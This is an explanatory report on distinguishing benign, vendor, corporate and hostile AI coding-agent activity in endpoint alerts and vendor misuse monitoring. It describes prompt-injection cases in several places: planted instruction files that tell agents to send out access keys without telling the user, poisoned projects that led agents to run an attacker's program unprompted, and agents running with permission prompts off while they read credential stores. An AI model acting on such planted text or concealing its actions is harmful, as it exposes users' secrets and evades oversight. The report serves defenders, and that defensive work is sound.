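# Telling Defensive, Vendor, Corporate and Hostile AI Agent Activity Apart from Outside

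## Four explanations for the same agent activity

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, such as running commands or using websites, towards a goal. Coding agents, which write and test software, now run on many office laptops, and other agents read mail, compare prices or pay bills through a browser. These agents log in to services, read credentials (passwords and the digital keys that stand in for them), run commands and send data over the internet. Intruders do the same, as do the tools security teams use to test their own defences, the software employers use to monitor their computers, and the code vendors (the companies that supply the models and the agent software) use to look for customers who break their rules. An outside observer, meaning anyone who sees an agent's effects but not its instructions, its operator or the vendor's records, often cannot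 tell which of these is at work.

In this composite but realistic example, one process (a running program) on a Windows laptop belonging to a company's web team does three things within ten minutes. It decrypts the passwords stored in the browser, fetches an installer with a download utility that comes with Windows, and opens an encrypted connection to a server that nobody in the security team recognises. The laptop runs endpoint detection, security software that watches what programs do and raises alerts or blocks them, and each event raises an alert. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, a security company's analysis of one week of alerts in June 2026, describes cases much like the password reading and the download. In both, a coding agent triggered the alerts.

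Most analysts would think of an attack first. Password-stealing malware collects what it can and sends it to the attacker, who uses it quickly. According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, a trade-press account of findings by the security company Elastic, attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection across 27 confirmed cases, so such an alert can't wait until morning. A familiar AI product in the record doesn't rule out an attack. Elastic found attackers who ran commands through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and through the ChatGPT desktop application. In one incident, a command read an internal infrastructure document and then extracted the saved passwords from the user's keychain.

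The company's own security staff may also have run the sequence on purpose. Defensive automation covers agents and scanners that test or protect systems with the owner's permission, and security suppliers now sell it ready-made. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) lists automated red and blue teaming, in which software plays the attacker and the defender, among CrowdStrike's products. In such an exercise, the installer would be a harmless dummy and the unfamiliar server would belong to the testers. The exercise checks whether the defences notice an intrusion, so a good one closely copies a real intruder and leaves little on the laptop to show that it is a test.

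Company telemetry is a more ordinary explanation. Telemetry is the records that software sends about its own use, and company telemetry goes to the organisation that owns the device or account. Anthropic's documentation explains how administrators can make Claude Code export its usage records to a collector they choose and prevent individual developers from redirecting them. An analyst who doesn't know about the collector sees data leaving for an unknown server. The download would then be the company's device-management system installing a monitoring program, and the password reading would be an audit of whether staff keep work passwords in the browser. Even carefully designed monitoring software can look intrusive. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents Agent Detector, a tool for finding AI agents that employees run without approval. It starts every hour with full system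 rights and reads configuration files and Windows' record of which programs have run. It collects no content or secrets, but an intruder surveying a new machine would look in many of the same places.

Vendor misuse monitoring, the work a vendor does to detect customers who break its rules, fits the sequence less well. Much of it can take place on the vendor's own servers, where it leaves no trace on the laptop. Some vendor checks do start from the customer's machine. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a safety check in which Claude Code's web-fetching tool, before opening a page, sends the site's hostname to an Anthropic server that compares it with a blocklist. The check runs even when the company buys the model through Amazon or Google, and turning off non-essential traffic does not stop it. A security team could therefore find regular connections to a vendor the company has no contract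 with. The download could be the agent software updating itself. The password reading is harder to explain, because a vendor has no need of browser passwords. It would fit only if anti-abuse code opened the browser's files for another reason, such as recognising a returning device, and the endpoint detection recorded the access without the reason.

A fifth case, probably the most common, is an ordinary agent doing its user's task clumsily. A developer asks an agent to test a web page that sits behind a login, and the agent's browser add-on decrypts the browser's stored data to reuse the session. Python is missing, so the agent tries to download the installer with any Windows utility that might work. Sophos observed OpenAI's agent Codex trying two such utilities in succession to download an installer from Python's official site.

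### How an agent's steps become processes and connections

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent acts on its model's output. Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools for acting on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent software sends the request to the model, usually over the internet. The model replies with a tool call, which is text naming a tool and what to do with it, in this case running the test suite. The software on the user's laptop then starts a shell, the shell starts the test program, and the operating system records each as a process with a parent. The software sends the test results back to the model, which replies with the next tool call,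 and this loop may repeat dozens of times. One task therefore produces two streams of traffic, one to the model and one to whatever the commands contact. The requests to the model may pass through a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its requests to an AI model. An agent that edits a file or fetches a page inside its own process leaves fewer traces because it doesn't start a shell.

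The operating system usually records an agent's actions under its user's name. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. *TClone* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a desktop, uses the term "ambient authority" for the access an agent inherits to the browser cookies, access keys and internal services that its user's account can reach. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* that in most logs the agent looks like a very busy employee.

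An agent's activity can be kept separate from its user's. Anthropic describes ways to confine Claude Code to a container, a virtual machine or a cloud session, apart from the user's other work. For online services, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends explicit delegation, in which the access token (the digital pass that a program shows to a service) names both the agent and the user who authorized it. A service that receives such a token can record that an agent acted for a user. When an agent instead drives a browser where its user is already logged in, the service can identify only the user.

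### Who sees what

Different parties hold the evidence that would separate the explanations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim of a harmful agent sees the agent's actions and network traffic, while the vendor holds logs that identify the account, and neither can match its evidence to the other's.

| Observer | What is visible | What is missing |
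|---|---|---|
| Operator of the website visited | Network address, pages requested, timing, any account that logs in, and the user-agent string (the name a web client gives itself in each request, which anyone can copy) | The instructions, the person or company behind the visit, the vendor, and often whether a human or an agent is visiting |
| Owner of the computer | Processes and their parents, commands, files opened, the user account, the agent's settings and any local transcript | Reliable proof of who or what prompted a step; agents that run in the cloud or inside a virtual machine; the vendor's account records |
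| Operator of the network | Destination, time and volume of each connection | The encrypted content, the process that opened the connection, laptops away from the office, models that run on the laptop itself |
| Operator of the gateway | Prompts and model replies, including tool calls, for requests that pass through it | Requests that take another route; what the commands went on to do |
| Vendor | Prompts, outputs, time, session and customer account | The actions themselves, beyond the text that the agent software sends back about them; whether the owner of the affected system agreed |

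Each kind of record has its own weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports two disguises that website operators have met, an attack with stolen passwords that used the name of a popular consumer agent and a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The owner of a computer can read the transcript Claude Code saves there, which is the closest available account of what the agent was doing. But *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, objects that the agent writes this log itself, in files its own tools can change. A gateway covers only the agents that use it, and Canale and Soulis note that most agents let the user choose another route by changing a single setting.

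The vendor's logs come closest to showing what someone asked for, but they expire. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days by default and offers some enterprise customers zero retention. When an operator runs an open model on private hardware, there are no vendor logs. Even when logs exist, the vendor must know which sessions to check. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the answer emerged only when Hugging Face's investigation was connected with OpenAI's.

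### Who runs it, who allowed it, what it is for

Observers of an incident tend to ask whether the activity is malicious, which combines three questions: who runs it (attribution), whether someone entitled to allow it did so (authorisation), and what it is meant to achieve (purpose).

Suppose the security team traces the process on the laptop to a coding agent that a developer, Ana, started that morning. That settles attribution but not authorisation. Ana may have let the agent work without asking her before each step, and the company may not permit that agent on its machines at all. Canale and Soulis make the general point that authorisation depends on identity and policy, so an analyst has to look it up and cannot infer it from what the program did. The purpose is also still unknown. The agent may have accessed the browser session for a login test that Ana requested. It may also have read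 a web page containing hidden instructions to collect passwords, an attack known as prompt injection. In that case the purpose was a stranger's, even though Ana runs the agent and authorised its session.

A contractor's scanner may truthfully state its owner and purpose and still probe a server the contract doesn't cover. A company that ordered a security test for this week knows that testing is authorised but does not yet know whether a particular login attempt comes from the testers or from an intruder.

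The damage doesn't reveal the purpose either. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The provider sees a flood of requests, much as it would in a deliberate attack, although the operator only wanted prices. Investigators with full access to the agent's machine can learn more, but they can't always determine why the agent acted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, sorts each action by whether the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent initiated it alone, and has a fourth category for actions that investigators cannot place. Models can respond differently to the same input, so even a complete reconstruction of the inputs may not yield a single explanation.

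### Clues that have lost value

Speed, work at odd hours, persistence after a refusal and automation itself used to suggest an intruder, because employees and their everyday software seldom showed them. A clue is useful only if it is more common under one explanation than another. Intruders still work fast and at night, but now ordinary agents do too. Ahmed remarks that no employee reads 400 emails in two minutes at 3 a.m., which is a good reason to suspect an agent but doesn't suggest that the agent is hostile. Persistence has lost the most value as a clue. Sophos says that switching to another tool after a block used to separate a live adversary from a simple script. Coding agents now do this routinely. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ, in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, says that an outsider's agent might not behave very differently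 from a company's own agent pushing against its limits.

Canale and Soulis state the underlying problem formally. Let β(p) stand for everything observable about how a program p behaves, such as its processes and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) for the names attached to it, such as its publisher and the services it contacts. Programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) while ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector that uses only β must then return the same result for both, whatever a and b are for. Their example is an agent and a script that runs the same commands while connected to a service unrelated to AI. The same reasoning covers an intruder and a hired tester who run identical commands. They concede that real programs are rarely exact twins and that finer measurements of timing might separate many agents from ordinary automation. Such measurements would still not show who had permission.

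Baker advises analysts to look at what happened before and after an attempted access. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by an engineering director at the data company Cribl, makes a similar argument from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. The least capable attackers in the study used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most capable about 20, so counting techniques does little to distinguish them. The piece recommends looking instead for account discovery, credential access, movement to another system and data collection in quick succession. Such a sequence is better evidence than any single alert. It helps less with the laptop, where password reading, a download and an outside connection already fall within ten minutes, and an agent struggling with a login test can produce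 all three.

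## Coding agents that set off intrusion alarms

Behavioural endpoint detection looks for suspicious actions rather than known malicious files. Whenever a program starts, the security software records the command and the parent process that launched it. It joins these records into a tree and adds other events, such as file changes, connections to servers and the decryption of passwords. Its rules describe combinations of events that intruders tend to produce. When events match a rule, the software either blocks the action and raises an alert, or silently records the match for analysts. Suppliers commonly sort matches by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as credential access or persistence (staying on a machine after a restart).

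In one chain that Sophos recorded, Claude Code used a shell to start a browser-control program. That program started Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Node.js started PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool. PowerShell then called the Windows function that decrypts data stored for the logged-in user. A rule that protects browser credentials is designed to block that call, and it matches on this last event alone. The earlier processes help an analyst trace where the PowerShell process came from. One of Elastic's rules automates this tracing by collecting the identifiers of all AI tool processes in its data and checking whether any of them appears among the ancestors of a process that raised an alert. The rule can therefore link an alert to an agent even when the program that raised it is several generations below the agent.

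Process ancestry doesn't capture everything an agent does. In *Commanding attention*, Griggs had Claude Code, running on a Linux machine, create a file in three ways. With the agent's built-in tool, the agent's own process wrote the file. With a local tool server, the records linked the agent to the server and the server to the file. With a tool server on another machine, the first machine recorded only an outgoing connection, and the file appeared in the other machine's records. An organisation that doesn't own the second machine would never see the file.

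### One week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos counted which of its rules matched activity started by coding agents on customers' Windows computers during seven days in June 2026. It counted each machine once per rule, however often an agent triggered that rule. Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocked hits, and execution, meaning attempts to run code in ways that attackers favour, made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a stricter protection mode that stopped agents from running programs with a low reputation score. None of those programs that Sophos examined looked malicious.

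The silent hits were distributed differently. Evasion (hiding from defences) accounted for 38.5%, and command and control (an intruder's communication with a captured machine) for 34.0%. Execution was third at 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents that make network calls, start child processes and write command lines resembling those of attackers.

All these figures are shares of the hits that agents caused, so they don't show how many machines were involved. Sophos does not report how many machines ran agents without any hit, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the study. Sophos also did not sort all the hits into benign and hostile cases, so the shares don't give the odds that an agent's alert is an attack.

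Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, analyzed alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert handling. Of 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks without an attacker and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, as real attacks. The attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. None of the alerts that companies' own agents set off was a confirmed compromise.

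This is the best available evidence that most such alarms are false, but Intezer sorted the alerts itself, and an attack that triggered no rule was not counted. A hijacked agent whose actions passed for ordinary development work could also have been counted as a false alarm. The low base rate of real attacks still matters when judging a single alert, and so does the unreliability of severity labels. At one customer, 55% of all alerts rated critical came from a single rule, triggered by a coding agent setting up a shell environment. The genuine installer of Anthropic's Claude desktop application triggered a rule named for ransomware.

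Fishbein measured a 685% increase in AI-related alerts between February and June 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that agents now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does, although elsewhere it gives the same factor as a difference in growth rates.

### What the individual alerts support

The evidence for an innocent explanation is strongest for the browser chain. The program that controlled the browser is part of a skill for operating browsers in GStack, a widely used pack of add-on skills for coding agents. In the recorded command, PowerShell takes encrypted data from its parent process, decrypts it and returns it, without contacting any server itself. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to match it. The process tree doesn't show what the parent did with the decrypted data or whether the user knew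 the skill would open stored logins. A tampered copy of the skill could produce the same tree up to the point where PowerShell returns the data.

The purpose of another Claude Code session is less clear. The agent closed the running browser and started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. It also listed the logins in Windows Credential Manager. Someone had started the agent with its permission prompts switched off, so nobody had to approve these steps. The script's file name suggests that it was meant to recover one particular password, but anyone could have given it that name. Sophos does not conclude whether the session was malicious, and says that listing the logins would by itself justify calling in an analyst.

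Codex's attempts to download Python look innocent mainly because every recorded address pointed to the same official installer. The agent first tried certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files, and a rule blocked it. One second later it tried again with a different place to save the file. Ten minutes after that it made several more attempts, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, and another rule blocked it. An intruder gains little from a genuine copy of Python unless other tools need it, so this was more likely a developer's agent with a missing dependency. The records don't include the task that required Python or the reason for the ten-minute gap, which could reflect a user's reply or other work by the agent.

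In another alert, the code editor Cursor used PowerShell to write a script to the startup folder, whose contents Windows runs each time the user logs in, and a persistence rule blocked it. The script's name refers to an application called EZConvert, so it seems more likely that a developer wanted that application to launch automatically. The name is weak evidence, though, and Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose. The contents and the user's request would probably show what the script was for.

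Some alerts deserve action even though no attacker caused them. Fishbein describes an agent that needed one access token but wrote every secret in the Mac's keychain, the system's password store, to a temporary file. For a while, any program able to read that file could have taken all of them.

### A public tunnel on a developer's Mac

Elastic investigated a case in July 2026 that stayed unresolved even though analysts could reconstruct several days of activity. The machine was a developer's Mac on which Claude Code was already in regular use. On 20 July, the security software flagged programs for private networks and tunnels as malicious files. A tunnel program connects outwards from a computer to an internet service that gives a web application on that computer a public address, so visitors can reach the application without any change to the firewall. On 21 July, a script in a temporary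 folder contacted an analytics server. The number of processes started by AI tools rose sharply the next day.

The main sequence of events came on 23 July, in sessions started with settings that let the agent skip permission prompts. A shell running under Claude Code requested a login page at a public tunnel address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and fetched a spending summary. The same session opened a tunnel to an application on the laptop through the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. It also installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. One was a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds, and the session checked whether the public login page still responded. The LaunchAgents could keep the application and its public address available after the session ended and after a restart.

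An analyst expecting an intruder would find this pattern familiar. Passwords went to an address on an anonymous free service, the repeated requests resembled malware checking in with its controller, and a program had set itself to start again. Some status messages were in Cyrillic script. This should count for very little, even though it may suggest a nationality, because many ordinary developers write in Russian.

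The rest of the record fits a developer who wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere. The destinations were well-known tunnel services. The LaunchAgents for the server, tunnels and watchdog shared one naming scheme, as one would expect from someone maintaining an application. The session published a local application, then tested a public address with a login page and a summary page. An intruder who already controlled a shell on the laptop would have had less need to use the login page, except perhaps to test access for later.

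These details make the developer's dashboard somewhat more likely, but Elastic doesn't choose between the two readings and advises analysts to document both. Its records don't include the exact tunnel command, which it reconstructed from typical use, or show who owned the application or who asked for the tunnel. The transcript that Claude Code saves could contain the request, if nobody had altered it. Even on the innocent reading, an internal application was open to anyone with the address and a password, so Elastic recommends treating such a sequence as high severity either way. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so analysts had to combine matches from separate rules for the unusual destinations, the child processes and the LaunchAgents.

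### What a trusted parent process proves

Claude Code on the Mac carried a valid digital signature, which shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. Canale and Soulis point out that the signature does not show what the program is currently doing. Many agents run inside general-purpose programs such as Node.js or the editor VS Code, which execute whatever code someone gives them.

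Canale and Soulis also measured how well process structure identifies agents. On one Windows laptop, they ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, five times each. One rule flagged any script interpreter that had an outgoing web connection and a shell among its children or grandchildren. It caught 9 of the 12 agents but also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads: an ordinary package installation and three workloads designed to behave like the agents. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in most runs. However, the sample is small, and they had corrected the detector after seeing some of the same cases. The experiment tested only whether a process belongs to an agent. It included no hostile agents, so it can't show that process structure separates them from legitimate ones.

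A correctly identified ancestor process can also mislead. The two researchers ran their tests with a coding agent, and in an early run the detector linked one test's tool server to that agent. The link was correct, since the agent had started the test, but irrelevant to what the test was meant to measure. The researchers had to launch later tests through a short-lived intermediate program to break that link.

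An agent's process can start an attacker's program without a model response or the approval of a command. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with projects that a user had marked as trusted. In Codex, a project's settings caused the agent to launch a process of the attacker's choice. In Claude Code, the agent's automatic checks on the project's version history ran a file that the project supplied. In both cases, the attacker's process would still descend from the signed agent.

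Analysts can also check what started the agent. Griggs describes attacks from 2025 in which malicious code in packages from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software, instructed trusted AI command-line tools already installed on victims' computers to search for credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. In tests of file creation, Griggs found nothing distinctive in the resulting records and recommends the usual signals, such as parent processes and access to sensitive files. An agent launched by a package installer, with no developer at a terminal or editor, would be suspicious. Even that is not conclusive, because build systems start agents from scripts and one agent can launch another.

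### Hijacked agents and the files they read

An attacker can also change what the agent reads without altering the process tree. Coding agents routinely load instruction files, project settings and documentation, and text in any of these can alter what the agent does. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes samples submitted to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. One was an instruction file that directed agents to send access keys and configuration files to an outside server as "maintenance" and not to mention this to the user. No scanner had flagged it after almost two months. Other samples changed Claude Code's settings so that prompts, source code and credentials would pass through an unknown company's server while the agent appeared to work normally.

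*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. The file directed coding agents to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code.

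The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into* (2026) covers an experiment by the AI Now Institute. Its researchers added a few files, including a note that recommended a bogus security check, to a copy of a popular Python library, then asked agents to test the project's security. Claude Code and Codex ran the attacker's program on the host computer without warning the user or asking for approval. The same files worked on four models from two vendors. In some runs, the newer models noticed that the program did not match its supposed source but ran it anyway. The attack works only when the agent is in a mode that lets it approve commands it judges safe and the project comes from someone else.

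In the experiment, the user asked for a security test, the agent was genuine, and the user's account was allowed to run programs. An analyst would have to inspect the project to find the hostile instruction, because the account, the parent process and the user's request would all look legitimate.

### Whether to exempt known agents

Security teams disagree about what to do with rules that keep matching legitimate agents. One argument for exemptions is that they save analysts' time. Across the noisiest rules in Fishbein's data, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign, and a team that chases all of them may overlook a public tunnel or a copied keychain. Blocking also interferes with legitimate work. The rules stopped every recorded attempt by Codex to get a legitimate installer from its official source. Fishbein therefore recommends tuning the old rules first.

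Exempting every process started under Claude Code or Cursor would remove much of this noise, but it would also exempt the bogus security check, the attacker's process launched from a settings file and the credential search on a victim's computer, all of which run under a trusted agent. Elastic argues that rules for detecting outcomes, such as access to credentials, unusual destinations and persistence, work better than trusting an agent's whole process tree. It advises analysts not to close an alert automatically because Claude or Cursor is among the ancestor processes.

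The Hacker News outlines a compromise based on the Sophos findings, in which teams would relax execution rules for known agents, limiting the exceptions by parent process, working folder or the reputation of the download source, and keep credential rules at full strength. Sophos has already adjusted one rule along these lines. That rule was written more than five years ago to catch attackers who disguised PowerShell commands with a kind of text formatting that agents now routinely produce.

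Attacks from poisoned projects can easily fall within these narrower exemptions, because the hostile files sit in the agent's own working folder and the agent is the parent process. A reputable download source is only limited evidence of safety, since one malicious project file that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra examined fetched its code from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The remaining credential rules would catch an attempt to decrypt browser passwords, but they might miss the theft of access keys stored as plain text in project files, which an agent may have a legitimate reason to read. The narrower exemptions therefore make sense for noisy download and formatting rules, provided that teams keep monitoring what agents read and where they send it.

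Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* describes a rule that matches when someone starts an agent with its permission prompts turned off. Its guidance is for analysts to check whether the session ran deliberately in an automated build or an isolated test machine, or on a developer's everyday workstation. Fishbein found that such launches were the largest source of false positives and also the main genuine risk, since malicious code is less likely to be stopped without the prompts. Administrators can disable this mode centrally, as The Hacker News recommends. That would not have stopped the AI Now experiment, which used milder modes in which the agent still asks for approval before running commands it considers risky.

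Fishbein also suggests isolating agents in a container or virtual machine. This limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but it can also hide the agent's actions from the security software on the host. In Canale and Soulis's tests, every detector missed an agent inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, because the agent's processes and connections did not appear in the host's records. A team that isolates its agents also needs monitoring inside the isolated environment.

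## How AI vendors watch for misuse, and the marker hidden in Claude Code

Vendors do most of their misuse monitoring, also called abuse detection, on their own servers. For about three months in 2026, Anthropic also ran a small part of its monitoring inside Claude Code, on its customers' computers, without telling them.

### From a prompt to a ban

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company checks for misuse while Claude works on an answer. Several classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, read the same text as the model. They are versions of Claude that Anthropic has instructed or trained to recognise particular violations. For uploaded images, a simpler check compares a short code computed from each file with the codes of known child sexual abuse material.

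Anthropic can act on a classifier's result while a conversation is still going on. If a user seems to want malware or spam, it can steer the model towards a safer answer by adding instructions to the system prompt (the text that the vendor or the agent software places ahead of the user's message). In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from answering at all. A steered answer may not look like a refusal, so a customer won't always know that a classifier flagged the conversation.

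Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. This can reveal an influence operation whose individual messages look harmless. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use to find sudden spikes, and check internal records against industry reports and hacker forums. Account and payment data are also relevant because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using stolen payment methods, coordinating several accounts to avoid detection, and returning under a new account after a ban.

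When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Customers can appeal. OpenAI also allows appeals and, according to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, asks for the user and organisation identifiers with each one.

A closed account is weak evidence of a hostile purpose. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists registration from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, alongside repeated violations of the rules, so someone in an unsupported country who only wanted help with a web page could lose their account. A refused request is even weaker evidence, and Anthropic notes that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

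### How long the vendor's evidence lasts

How long Anthropic keeps data depends on the product, the model and whether a classifier has flagged the conversation. The table combines Anthropic's terms for businesses (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*) and private customers (*How long do you store my data?*) with the special rule in *Covered Models*. The API is the interface other programs use to send requests to a model.

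| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs sent through the API | Up to 30 days as standard |
| Chats and coding sessions saved in an account | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days on Anthropic's own storage |
| Conversations that classifiers flag as violations | Up to two years |
| Classifier scores for those conversations | Up to seven years |
| Prompts and outputs of "Covered Models" | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion unless a safety investigation or the law requires more |

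Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable ones. The list in November 2026 ran up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and the retention rule also applies when these models run on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule with attacks that no single request would reveal, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

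Business customers with confidential data objected to the data retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to relax it in September. For now, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal purposes without retention. A planned system will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In August, OpenAI announced a different approach that runs the safety checks without keeping prompts and outputs.

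Under these terms, unflagged prompts sent through the API can be deleted long before flagged ones. The vendor's older records therefore over-represent activity that looked suspicious when it happened, and an investigator who needs the innocent request behind an odd event has to ask for it early.

### Recognising distillation

The misuse that led to the marker was mainly distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids customers to train models on Claude's outputs without its permission. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than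 16 million exchanges, and MiniMax collected over 13 million of these.

A single prompt from such a campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic's example tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, and an honest customer might ask for the same. The campaign was recognisable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. To find such patterns, Anthropic has built classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting, which recognises a client by its technical or behavioural traits. One detector looks for prompts that make the model write out its reasoning step by step, because such text is valuable for training.

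Linking accounts to each other is easier than linking them to a company. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts had synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic named the companies behind the campaigns using network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the data that accompanies a prompt, not its text). It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and nearly half of that traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The quick switch is weaker evidence, since many ordinary customers also move to new models quickly.

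Anthropic says that it is highly confident in these attributions and that other companies had in some cases observed the same actors. It has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check which accounts belonged to whom. The general charge has some independent support. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found substantial signs of distillation, mainly from American models, in most of the Chinese models they examined. Such tests can't show who collected the outputs or how, and a model might also pick up another model's habits from text on the public web.

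Resellers make misuse harder for vendors to detect. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accuses bought access through proxy services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI has similarly accused DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee described in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

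When customers go through a reseller, the vendor is almost an outside observer too. It sees the reseller's account and payment details but may not know who typed the prompt. Closing the account also cuts off any unrelated customers whose requests went through it.

### Wrong bans and refused defenders

Anthropic's monitoring can catch misuse late, and the company also closes some accounts by mistake. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the accounts had already collected a great deal of material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals for January to June 2025.

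Roughly one appeal in 35 succeeded, and Anthropic reversed about 0.15% of all bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because most banned users did not appeal, and the published totals don't separate fraudsters who had no reason to try from honest users who gave up. The reversals show only that wrongful bans happen, on the order of a thousand in half a year by Anthropic's later judgement. The figures also leave out refusals of individual requests, which cause trouble for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

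Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, while investigating an intrusion that later turned out to come from OpenAI's test agents. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this required submitting real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control servers. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

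That month's version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* shows how such a block can happen. The safeguards stopped requests that might indicate high-risk work or prohibited work, such as mass data theft or ransomware development. A log of a data theft contains the commands used in it, so a classifier that reads only the text has to infer from a few surrounding words whether the sender is studying the commands or preparing to run them. Adding "I am investigating an attack" doesn't help, since an attacker can write that too. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused it, and Anthropic may not have been among them.

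Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run on their own machines before an incident.

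### Vetted access for security work

The text of a request doesn't reveal who is asking, so vendors can verify the customer. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes how Claude Code refused a request and pointed to an application form. A few days after registering, Helton had approval for dual-use work, meaning techniques useful to both attackers and defenders.

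Anthropic expanded this arrangement in October 2026, and its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face was doing. It is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems through authorised attacks. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

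An organisation that wants Defense Access supplies its registration details, describes its security work and attests that it uses measures such as multi-factor authentication. An individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approved customers must normally accept data retention so that Anthropic can keep looking for misuse. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level.

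From the checks, Anthropic learns who the customer is but much less about any particular request. Applicants for Red Team Access also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though Anthropic doesn't see the individual approvals. A dishonest employee of an approved firm, or someone who stole that employee's login, would start with the same relaxed safeguards, which is why Anthropic insists on retention.

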